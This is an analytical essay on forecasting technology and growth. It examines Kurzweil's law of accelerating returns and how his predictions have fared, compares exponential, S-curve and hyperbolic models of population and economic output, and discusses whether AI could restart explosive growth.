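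Cost data are also limited to things people can already buy. Kurzweil's hardware curve, for example, tracks how much computing a given sum will buy, not what a computer will be able to do with it. Even for familiar products, prices may not reflect changes in what the product can do. Farmer and Lafond's data include television sets, which improved so much over the years that prices from different years are hardly for the same product. They wanted to adjust for quality but found the work prohibitive.

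When an ability is entirely new, there may be no series to extend. A few years before 1945, most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were possible, and Grace (2015) notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that nobody in 1940 had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT. A thousand years of data on gunpowder and later chemical explosives could not have revealed the energy in an atomic nucleus. Engineers had, by contrast, been testing rockets for years before one crossed an ocean, so anyone who knew how speed and range were related could have extended the right trend.

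## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

A forecast that extends a single trend can fail if the trend stalls, as the serial speed of computer chips did in about 2004. Kurzweil accepts that every technology stalls eventually, but argues that a broader measure, such as how much computing a dollar buys, keeps growing because people find a new method when the old one reaches its limit. He calls this the law of accelerating returns, and thinks it holds for every evolutionary process, from the first living cells to computer chips.

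### The argument

Kurzweil builds the law from four premises:

1. People use the best tools of one generation to make the next. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, so better computers speed up the work of replacing them.
2. As computing gets cheaper and more useful, people spend more on improving it, and this raises the growth rate itself.
3. Any single method follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then very fast, and levels off as it nears a limit.
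4. When one method nears its limit, another takes over, and the series of S-curves adds up to continuous growth.

Together, the premises imply that computing power per dollar grows exponentially and that its growth rate also rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth.

Kurzweil's evidence for the last two premises is that computing has used five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. He expected that by 2019 engineers would run out of ways to shrink transistors and would start building circuits in three dimensions, perhaps from carbon nanotubes.

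Exponential growth usually ends when a resource runs out. Rabbits in a new habitat, for example, multiply until they are short of food and space. Kurzweil argues that technological growth depends mainly on better tools and human ingenuity, which are much harder to exhaust. He accepts that physics limits computing, but in 2001 he did not expect anyone to come near that limit before 2100.

The 2001 essay applies the law to all technology. By the time of *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil had limited it to information technologies. Critics had pointed out that razors went from one blade to two to four, and asked why there was no eight-blade razor. Kurzweil answered that razors are "not (yet) an information technology". The restriction is reasonable, but it brings back the reference-class problem, because someone has to decide which technologies count as information technologies.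 Kurzweil, for example, decided that medicine had just become one.

### The two-step model

Kurzweil turns the first two premises into a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, and W people's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to V:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow exponentially, as in Moore's law.

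The second step adds N, the amount people spend on computation, which grows at its own steady rate g. People now gain knowledge at a rate proportional to N × V, the total amount of computing they do. The solution is

V(t) = V₀ × exp[(abN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)].

The growth rate of V is now abN, so it doubles whenever spending doubles. If spending doubles every ten years and computing power initially grows at 10% a year, it will be growing at 20% a year after one decade and 40% after two.

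The solution Kurzweil printed is wrong. It has the form A × (B^(Ct))^(Dt), which simplifies to A × B^(CDt²). On that curve, the growth rate would rise in equal steps, such as from 10% to 20% to 30%, instead of doubling. But his equations do produce a double exponential, so the error does not weaken his argument.

The assumption that the rate of learning is proportional to computing power matters much more. If doubling computing power sped up learning by only 41%, because engineers had already found the easy improvements, computing power in the first step of the model would grow roughly with the square of time. Its percentage growth rate would keep falling.

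### The 49 machines

To test the model, Kurzweil plotted 49 famous calculators and computers from the twentieth century by how many calculations per second they gave for $1,000, after inflation. On a logarithmic chart, the points curved upwards instead of forming a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. The formula he fitted to the data is

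calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

For 1900 this gives 10^−5, or one calculation every 28 hours. For 2000 it gives 2.5 billion calculations per second.

The formula agrees with the model less well than it seems to. The formula's growth rate rises 3.4-fold in a century. Since the model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, spending on computation should also have risen only 3.4-fold between 1900 and 2000, or about 1.2% a year. It surely rose far more between the census machines and the personal computer, so extra spending must have sped up progress much less than the model assumes.

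### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most striking figure is that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001. He assumes that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade counts at the rate it reaches by its end, the total is

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

This overstates the sum, because progress is slower than that for most of each decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is

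(10/ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14,800 years.

Kurzweil also wrote that a century of progress would take only 25 calendar years, and he seems to have used the same shortcut there. Applying each decade's closing rate to the whole decade gives exactly 100 years of progress in that time. If the rate grows continuously, 25 calendar years produce 67 years of progress, and reaching 100 takes almost 30.

Both totals are enormous, and they would be larger still if the doubling time were shrinking, as Kurzweil thought. The bigger problem is that nobody has defined a year of progress. Kurzweil inferred the rate from the shrinking gaps between milestones such as the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web, and the physicist Theodore Modis has criticised this method. Anyone can check the formula for computing, however, because chip speeds and prices are published.

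### The formula and real chips

To turn the formula into dates for AI, Kurzweil estimated the human brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing in about 2023, and one cent would buy it in about 2037. By about 2049, $1,000 would buy the equivalent of ten billion brains.

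Calculations vary in precision, and a chip can do more of them per second if it uses fewer binary digits, or bits, for each number. Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onwards assume the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he expected to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The fairest comparison is therefore with AI chips running at low precision, such as 8 bits.

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* lists several chips by speed and price, but two of its entries need correcting. The 8-bit speed it gives for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 is actually the card's 32-bit speed, and its figure for the H100 assumes a shortcut that doubles the nominal speed by skipping some calculations involving zeros. For a newer chip, Google's TPU v6e, Epoch AI gives 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, equivalent to about 4.5 × 10^14 8-bit calculations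 per second for $1,000.

| Forecast or chip | Precision | Calculations per second per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's formula for 2023 | Neural-network calculations | 1.1 × 10^16 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10^13 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 8-bit | 6.5 × 10^13 |
| Google TPU v5e (estimated price) | 8-bit | 8.3 × 10^13 |
| Google TPU v6e | 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 |
| Kurzweil's formula for 2026 | Neural-network calculations | 1.1 × 10^17 |

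The formula's value for 2026 is about 240 times what the TPU v6e provides, and its value for late 2018 already matches the chip's. Even at the lowest precision, with every single-bit operation counted as a calculation, the chip would fall short of the 2026 value by a factor of 30.

The growth rate is also much lower than the formula implies. Under the formula, computing power per dollar should be doubling in less than 11 months by 2026, but Epoch AI measured a doubling time of 2.1 years for graphics processors used in machine learning and 2.5 years for those in general. If the TPU v6e's successors improve at the faster of these rates, it will take another 11 or 12 years before $1,000 buys the computing power Kurzweil estimated for one brain.

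Kurzweil argued that errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power hardly matter, because growth in computing soon makes up for them. By his formula, if the true figure were 100 times higher, the date would be about six years later. With a doubling time of 2.1 years, it would be 14 years later.

Kurzweil's own later figures also fall short of the formula. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil (2024) reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did in 2005, a doubling roughly every 16 months. The formula implies a 220,000-fold increase from 2005 to 2023. The scale of his new chart, which covers 1939 to 2023, ends at 10^15 calculations per second per $1,000, less than a tenth of the formula's value for 2023.

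The new chart also has a different shape. In 2001 Kurzweil stressed that the points did not form a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and in 2010 he still called the growth "doubly exponential". In 2024 he describes the trend as a roughly straight line, which is ordinary exponential growth. He still writes that the world is on schedule for a Singularity in about 2045.

### Predictions with dates

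Kurzweil has attached dates to many forecasts, so other people can check them. These are some of the most important:

| Prediction | When he made it | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer defeats the world chess champion | Mid-1980s | By 1998 | Happened in 1997 |
| Medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year | 2001 | By 2011 | Has not happened |
| $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | 2001 | About 2023 | Short by a factor of about 44 |
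| Computers match human intelligence | 1999 and 2005 | By 2029 | Open |
| Microscopic robots can scan the brain from inside | 2001 | By 2030 | Open |
| The Singularity | 2005 | About 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will be able to pass as human by 2029. Passing as human is different from being AGI, since a machine might hold a convincing conversation and still be unable to do many kinds of work.

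Kurzweil has moved his forecast about life expectancy and, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), now expects people to reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than time passes, by 2029. His 2009 claim about rejuvenation by 2024 has failed. Yet the technology he thought would drive these changes has improved very quickly. His 2024 book reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997% since 2005. Even with cheaper sequencing, doctors still have to find out which treatments work.

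### How people have scored the predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009 in detail. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, Kurzweil counted 108 predictions for that year and rated 89 of them entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In a fuller review of the book, published in October 2010, he counted 147 predictions and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and three wrong.

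Stuart Armstrong organised an independent check, which he describes in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. Nine people answered his own call, and a second group volunteered through the website Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019.

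| Judges | Year predicted | Number of predictions | Right or mostly right | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 65% |

The volunteers' percentages are shares of all individual ratings. About half of the ratings for the 2019 predictions were plain "false". Five predictions had failed in the view of every volunteer who rated them. These included phone calls with three-dimensional images and a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. One of the best-rated predictions was that people would use near-unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did.

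A score of 30% or 42% is hard to judge because nobody recorded what other well-informed people expected in 1999, which would have given a baseline. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because many of the predictions were specific, and he called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Some of the predictions were easy, however. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked Kurzweil wrong for saying that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, then right for adding that most local roads would still be conventional.

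Many of the forecasts also depend on one another. For example, several predictions about clothing, jewellery and furniture may come true or fail together, depending on whether computers become too small to notice. The 172 statements therefore provide much less evidence than 172 independent forecasts would.

### The objection that the wording is vague

Much of the gap between Kurzweil's scores and the volunteers' comes from how they interpreted the predictions. John Rennie, a former editor of *Scientific American*, argued in IEEE Spectrum that many of the predictions have too many loopholes to be proved wrong. In 2005, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. This was false if taken literally, but if it meant that phones and other small devices would do a computer's work, it was already coming true when he said it, since smartphones such as the BlackBerry and the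 Treo were on sale by 2002.

Kurzweil replied that critics picked out a few apparent failures and ignored the rest of his predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he counted this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and wore iPods as pins. He had also said that computer displays would project images onto the eye. He defended this prediction by citing a few military and commercial products, and noted that he had never said such displays would be common.

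He also argued that the book made forecasts for decades rather than single years, so a prediction that came true slightly late was "essentially correct". This is fair for some of the predictions. Telephone translation, for example, was not on sale in early 2009, but several phone apps offered it by December. His claim that three-dimensional chips were already in common use is harder to defend. Rennie cited a 2008 market survey's forecast that they would make up only about 6% of the non-memory chip market by 2015.

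Readers can interpret any single prediction generously, but Kurzweil's method depends on getting the timing right. He says he began studying trends because inventors usually fail by launching a product too early or too late. An inventor who planned a business around Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 would have needed them to come true as stated and on time.

### Paul Allen and the software problem

Kurzweil accepts that fast hardware alone will not make a computer think, and calls such hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". His preferred solution in 2001 was to scan the brain in detail and copy its design.

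In October 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves criticised this part of the argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They wrote that scientists would have to understand human cognition deeply before anyone could write the software, and that such understanding does not grow exponentially. They described a "complexity brake", in which the more researchers learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, and the more often they have to extend or replace their theories.

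AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three possible sources of the software in Allen and Greaves's argument: a detailed understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent system built from scratch. Allen and Greaves doubted that any would work by 2045. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* retells their comparison with a bird, whose flight an engineer could not simulate from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together. AI Impacts comments that Allen gives too little support for his claims for readers to evaluate them.

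Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and not *The Singularity Is Near*, which he wrote in 2005 to answer critics who said that software was "stuck in the mud" or that the brain was too complicated. One of his answers is that the brain's design can't be unmanageably complex, because the genome contains it. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, puts the genome at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, small enough to fit easily on an ordinary computer.

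This limits how long the description is, but not how hard it is to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, but people needed centuries to learn to play well. The genome also leaves out whatever a brain learns after birth.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* traces the disagreement between Kurzweil and Allen to how fast people gain the understanding needed to write the software. Kurzweil thinks this understanding grows exponentially and will arrive in time to use the hardware, whereas Allen thinks its growth will slow down. Neither side had a measured series for understanding like the one Kurzweil had for computing power.

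Since then, AI developers have made rapid progress by training large language models on enormous amounts of text, without the detailed understanding of the brain that both sides emphasised. Kurzweil had also suggested a similar route in 2001, which was to train neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to be able to read by the 2010s and then work through the world's literature. Allen and Greaves also allowed for software built from scratch, but the mathematical results of 2026 show that they were wrong about how capable it could become without a science of cognition.

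One commenter on Armstrong's results noticed a similar pattern in the predictions for 2019. Kurzweil expected too much change in hardware and biology but did better on software such as speech recognition and translation. If computers match human intelligence by 2029, Kurzweil will have been right about the date, but his formula will have overestimated the hardware by a factor of hundreds. The correct date would then be weak evidence for the law he used to support it.

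### Whether a new method always arrives

The fourth premise, that a new method takes over from the old one, has the least support. Computing has changed methods four times. Kurzweil attributes these changes to research pressure. For example, engineers in the 1950s had a strong reason to develop transistors because they could no longer make vacuum tubes smaller and cheaper. He adds that storing or processing a bit takes so little matter and energy that there is plenty of room for further methods.

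With only four successes, Laplace's rule gives a five-in-six chance that the next change will also succeed. Even this estimate may be too high, because Kurzweil chose computing for growth that had already lasted through so many changes. Technologies for which nobody found a successor would not have produced such a chart.

Research pressure also failed to restore the growth of serial speed after 2004, although chip makers had strong reasons to want it. They put more processors on each chip instead. This helped neural networks, whose calculations can run in parallel, much more than it helped programs that have to run one step at a time. Whether multiprocessor chips count as a successor depends on which measure the forecaster uses.

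Computing power per dollar did keep growing, and Kurzweil deserves credit for expecting that. But the premise doesn't determine how fast a new method will improve. The graphics processors that Epoch AI measured doubled their performance per dollar about every two years, which is closer to the pace Kurzweil reported for 1950 to 1966 than to his figure for 2001.

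## Exponentials, S-curves and hyperbolas: which curve the past supports

Kurzweil expected each method of computing to follow an S-curve, while computing as a whole kept growing exponentially or faster. A forecaster who has seen only the rising part of a curve has to judge whether it will level off (an S-curve), keep growing by the same percentage (an exponential), or reach infinity on a date that can be calculated (a hyperbola).

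### Three growth laws

The curves differ in how the percentage growth rate changes as the quantity, N, gets larger:

| Curve | Growth law | Percentage growth rate | Size at time t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | dN/dt = rN | Constant | N₀e^(rt) |
| S-curve (logistic) | dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) | Falls to zero as N approaches K | K/(1 + e^(−r(t − tₘ))) |
| Hyperbola | dN/dt = N²/C | Rises in proportion to N | C/(tₛ − t) |

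Here r is a continuous growth rate (7% a year is an r of 0.068), K is the S-curve's ceiling, and tₘ is when the S-curve reaches half of K. C is a constant, and tₛ is when the hyperbola reaches infinity. It does so because each doubling takes half the remaining time. If tₛ is 100 years away, the quantity doubles in 50 years, again in the next 25 and again in the next 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

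Early measurements can't show whether growth has a ceiling. Suppose yearly sales of a product start at one unit and at first double every year. The table compares unlimited growth with growth towards each of two ceilings.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 8 | 256 | 250 | 204 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

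After five years the three columns differ by only 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 15 the largest figure is 34 times the smallest. As with Goodman's grue, the same observations fit rules whose later predictions differ. A hyperbola is also hard to recognise long before its infinity date. Three hundred years before that date, the quantity grows by 0.33% a year, and 30 years later the rate has risen only to 0.37%.

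Once growth starts to slow, a forecaster can estimate the ceiling. If the growth rate was r at the start and is g now, the logistic law gives

K = N/(1 − g/r).

If growth has slowed from 10% a year to 9%, the ceiling is ten times the current size. But if the true current rate is 9.5%, the ceiling is 20 times the current size, and if it is 8.5%, the ceiling is less than seven times. An error of half a point matters much less once growth has slowed to 5%, because the estimate stays between 1.8 and 2.2 times the current size, but by then the quantity is already halfway to its ceiling.

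### The population formula of 1960

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population in the journal *Science*. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, give it as

N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the curve is practically a hyperbola. It reaches infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, the date the article's title calls "Doomsday". For 1990, the formula gives a population of 179 billion / (2026.87 − 1990)^0.99, or about 5.0 billion.

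| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion |
| 13 November 2026 | Infinite | About 8.3 billion |

In 1990, thirty years after publication, the formula's figure for world population was only about 6% too low, but the growth law behind it had already failed. The formula implied growth of 2.7% a year by then, while the population was growing by about 1.7%. The total was still close because the population had been running ahead of the formula in the 1960s and 1970s. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) points out that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. A forecaster who checked the growth rate would have noticed the failure long before one who checked only the total.

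The formula worked for as long as it did because of a feedback between people and technology. More people had more ideas, and those ideas improved farming, which fed more people. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the number of people, the result is a hyperbola. Until about 1800, according to Roodman, most people lived barely above subsistence, so a better way to grow wheat mainly led to more people. In the past century, families in most of the world have become richer and had fewer children. Demographers call this change in family size the demographic transition. New ideas still raise output, but extra output no longer produces extra people.

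### Yakovenko's reanalysis

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko (2025) revisits the formula with data from 10,000 BC to 2023. He plots one divided by the population, because on a hyperbola this falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. The points form a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, and that line reaches zero in 2030.

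Before 1700 the population followed a slower curve, nearly exponential at first, which would have reached infinity in the year 3130. A forecaster in 1690 could have fitted thousands of years of data well and still missed the infinity date implied by growth after 1700 by eleven centuries. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, because carbon dioxide in the air rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. This close match can't show how much of the growth fossil fuels caused, since medicine, farming and trade were also changing.

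To remove the infinity, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

N = 263 billion/√((2030 − year)² + 32²).

Far from 2030, this curve is almost the same as a hyperbola. It peaks in 2030 at about 8.2 billion people, then falls just as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s.

Yakovenko's forecast already looks doubtful. The UN's population figure for 2026 is above his maximum, although he fitted the curve to World Bank data, which run slightly lower. The curve also implies growth of only 0.4% in 2026, about half the actual rate. To reach 5.8 billion by 2062, the population would have to fall by an average of 75 million a year. Only about 60 million people now die each year, so births would have to almost stop or deaths rise steeply. Yakovenko acknowledges that the peak might come a decade or two late.

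The date of the peak comes partly from Yakovenko's choice of formula, which puts the peak at the date when the old hyperbola would have reached infinity. Other researchers had fitted infinity dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 to data up to 2000, and all three worked reasonably well. Only 2030 also fits the later data, but that is true only for Yakovenko's way of bending the curve. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had bent it so that population levelled off instead of falling, and Yakovenko shows that this version fits the recent data poorly. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues warn that fitting such a formula to data far from its infinity date gives large errors in its constants, even if the curve seems to match the data perfectly.

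### Growth in jumps or in one long curve

Growth in total economic output has slowed less than growth in population, so some researchers have looked for the long-run pattern in output instead. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) describes two million years of world output as three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In each period output grew a few hundredfold, at about a hundred times the rate of the period before. Hanson wrote that this "weakly suggests" a new period within the next century, in which output would double in days.

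World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so growth a hundred times faster would double it in about ten weeks. At that rate, output would grow a few hundredfold in about a year and a half. If growth then sped up another hundredfold, output would double every 17 hours, and the same few hundredfold growth would take less than a week. Roodman argues in a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity* that if the jumps keep coming, a series of exponentials also ends in something like infinity. But the pattern rests on only two jumps, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and we can't tell from it what would cause a third.

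Roodman instead fitted a single curve to the whole period since 10,000 BC. In his model, the growth rate of output Y is

s × Y^B,

where s is a constant. A B of 0 gives an exponential and a B of 1 gives a hyperbola like von Foerster's. Any value above 0 leads to infinity on a finite date. Roodman's estimate is about 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast. He also added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention changes everything that follows.

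His data start at $1.6 billion a year, from an estimated 4 million people living on $400 each, and end at $73.6 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 prices. Starting from 2019, the model gives an even chance that output reaches infinity by 2047 and makes it almost certain by the end of the century. The 95% range of 16 years either side of 2047 covers only uncertainty about the median date, not the full spread of possible dates. It also leaves out the possibility that the growth law is wrong, so it is much too narrow as a forecast of the real economy.

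Roodman tested the law with hindcasts, comparing actual output at each date with many simulated paths. If the model were right, the actual values would be scattered evenly between the lowest and highest paths. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, and all four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. The Industrial Revolution was too sudden for the model, and recent growth has been too slow and steady.

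The years since 2019 continue the second pattern. The smooth curve behind Roodman's date of 2047 implies output of about $130 trillion in 2026 and growth of more than 8% a year. Output has actually grown about 3% a year since 2019, which puts it near $90 trillion. A shortfall of this size is consistent with a model that includes random shocks, but the shortfalls have now lasted for more than three decades.

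### How good the ancient data are

Any curve that begins in 10,000 BC depends on estimates of how many people were alive then. Roodman quotes Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose population figures are widely used, as admitting that they occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky."

The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that growth rates rose in proportion to population throughout history. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) found that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this was part of a longer acceleration. A single jump from slow to fast growth fits the evidence at least as well.

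Whether ancient population growth appears to accelerate depends on the estimate for AD 1. Suppose there were 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500. Growth then accelerated, with the population doubling about every 1,800 years before AD 1 and every 1,300 years afterwards. If the true figure for AD 1 was 300 million, growth slowed, and the doubling time rose from about 1,600 years to 2,600.

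Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in the comments that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too unreliable to use. He still preferred continuous acceleration because it needs fewer adjustable numbers than a series of separate exponentials and fits the better data after 1500. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mainly tested a B of exactly 1, although any B above 0 eventually leads to infinity. Both replies are reasonable, but without the ancient figures, most of the case for acceleration comes from the past few centuries, which include only one industrial revolution.

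### Whether AI could restore the feedback

Roodman illustrates the old feedback with an imaginary economy that has one unit each of workers, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If people use the output to double everything except technology, output doubles too. Repeating this doubles it again, so growth is exponential. If they also double technology, each input produces twice as much and output rises fourfold. They now have four times as much to invest, which triples all four and multiplies output by nine, and the next round multiplies it by 49.

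*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) argues that this process explains why world growth sped up over 10,000 years, and that the demographic transition explains why income per person in the richest countries has grown at a steady rate for the past 150 years. Extra output still buys machines and research, but it no longer increases the number of workers and inventors. AI could change that if it did the work of people, because a country could buy chips and run more copies of an AI researcher faster than it could raise and train more scientists. More output would again lead to more workers, more ideas and more output. Davidson considers whether this could raise world growth above 30% a year by 2100. Roodman also calls AI the most plausible route to another economic explosion. His model gives an even chance of growth reaching 30% a year by 2043, according to *Some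 thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*.

The argument is stronger than just extending Roodman's curve, because it explains both the past acceleration and the recent steadiness. But it depends on AI being able to replace people in nearly all work, which the economic record can't confirm. If some essential tasks still needed humans, the number of people would limit growth. Natural resources could also run short. When Roodman added resources to his model that the economy uses up faster as it grows, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse.

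Modern data show little sign of acceleration. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, find that productivity, or output from a given amount of labour and capital, has grown by roughly equal steps instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, its growth rate falls from 1% to 0.5% by the time it reaches 200. On this evidence, even an exponential curve rises too steeply to fit the data. But people did the research in those economies, so the result doesn't rule out a change if machines take over that work.

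Total output might also be a poor early indicator. Christiano described an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. If it doubles every two years, it adds only about 0.4 percentage points to overall growth when it makes up 1% of the economy, and four points about seven years later, when it makes up 10%.

### Charts of milestones

Kurzweil based one version of his chart of shrinking gaps between milestones on a list by Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) explains how he compiled the 28 milestones from 13 sources. They begin with the Big Bang and end with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, dated 1995.

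Modis assumes that a milestone's importance equals the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and that all the milestones are equally important. The complexity score he gives each milestone therefore depends only on the dates. It is proportional to one divided by the gap that follows, so a milestone followed by a 50-year gap scores twice as much as one followed by a 100-year gap.

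An S-curve and an exponential describe these scores about equally well, apart from the latest one, which the exponential overestimates. Their forecasts have almost nothing in common:

| Milestone | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis plots the scores against the milestone's number, not its date. On his exponential, each gap is a bit less than half the one before, so all future milestones bunch up before about 2022. Plotted against the calendar, that is a hyperbola. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one directly to the version of the list that Kurzweil used and got

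milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year).

This formula gives about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per century in 1829. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who used entirely different sources, gave almost the same formula, with an infinity date of 2027. Korotayev was struck by the agreement and by how close both dates are to von Foerster's. But he doesn't expect an explosion, because population growth stopped following a hyperbola decades before the infinity date, and he thinks the pace of milestones has begun to slow in the same way.

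The two lists may agree because their compilers were looking back from the same time. Kurzweil's version has 27 milestones between 10 billion years ago and five years ago, with about three in each tenfold drop in age, such as from a million years to 100,000. Anyone who picked about three memorable events from each of these ranges would get a hyperbola that reaches infinity close to the year they made the list, so a medieval scholar using the same method would have found a singularity in the Middle Ages.

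Modis raised this possibility himself, after someone told him he should have included Facebook. He wondered whether people would remember it, or even the internet, in a thousand years, and noted that fading memory alone could make history seem to accelerate. He answered that the greatest milestones will not be forgotten, and that those since the Renaissance influence his forecast most. This answer addresses forgotten events, but not the tendency to rank recent ones too highly.

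Modis also gives a physical reason to expect an S-curve. Cream stirred into coffee forms a pattern that is simple at first, complicated halfway through and simple again once the two have mixed. He expects the complexity of human society to rise and fall in the same way. But unlike the cup, which is a closed system, the Earth receives constant energy from the Sun. The comparison also doesn't indicate when complexity would peak.

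### How AI changed Modis's forecast

In 2002, Modis used an S-curve to predict that the next milestone would come in about 2033. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, he counted the lack of any new milestone since the 1990s as support for that curve. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counts AI as a milestone reached in 2023, ten years early, fits another S-curve, and puts the next milestone at 2050 to 2052. By his own count, the first S-curve's date was wrong, but the exponential did worse, since it required five milestones by 2021.

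Modis also changed the list, which now covers only human history, with 14 milestones from the control of fire to AI. He produced these by grouping 128 suggestions. The suggestions came from the astronomer Carl Sagan's calendar of cosmic history, a Nobel laureate, Modis and a colleague, and ChatGPT, with a few additions from other scientists. Modis checked and edited ChatGPT's 25 entries.

Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, uses the same 14 milestones and again expects the next around 2050. It is more cautious, calling the method a heuristic and leaving open whether the acceleration will continue. The gaps after the last few milestones are:

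| Milestone | Approximate date | Years until the next |
|---|---|---|
| Renaissance and printing press | 1513 | 287 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1800 | 103 |
| Modern physics and electricity | 1903 | 46 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA and transistor | 1949 | 46 |
| Internet and genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 |
| AI, big data and social media | 2023 | Unknown |

No gap is longer than the one before it, so the milestones haven't slowed down. The forecast decline comes from fitting a curve to gaps that are shrinking more slowly than they used to. Dating AI to 2033 would lengthen the last known gap to 38 years and cut the internet's score by about a quarter.

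The last entry groups social media with AI and dates both to 2023. If social media had its own entry at, say, 2008, the internet's gap would shrink to 13 years and its score would more than double. The scores would then climb steeply until the present, with much less sign of a peak.

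## Vinge's argument that prediction will fail

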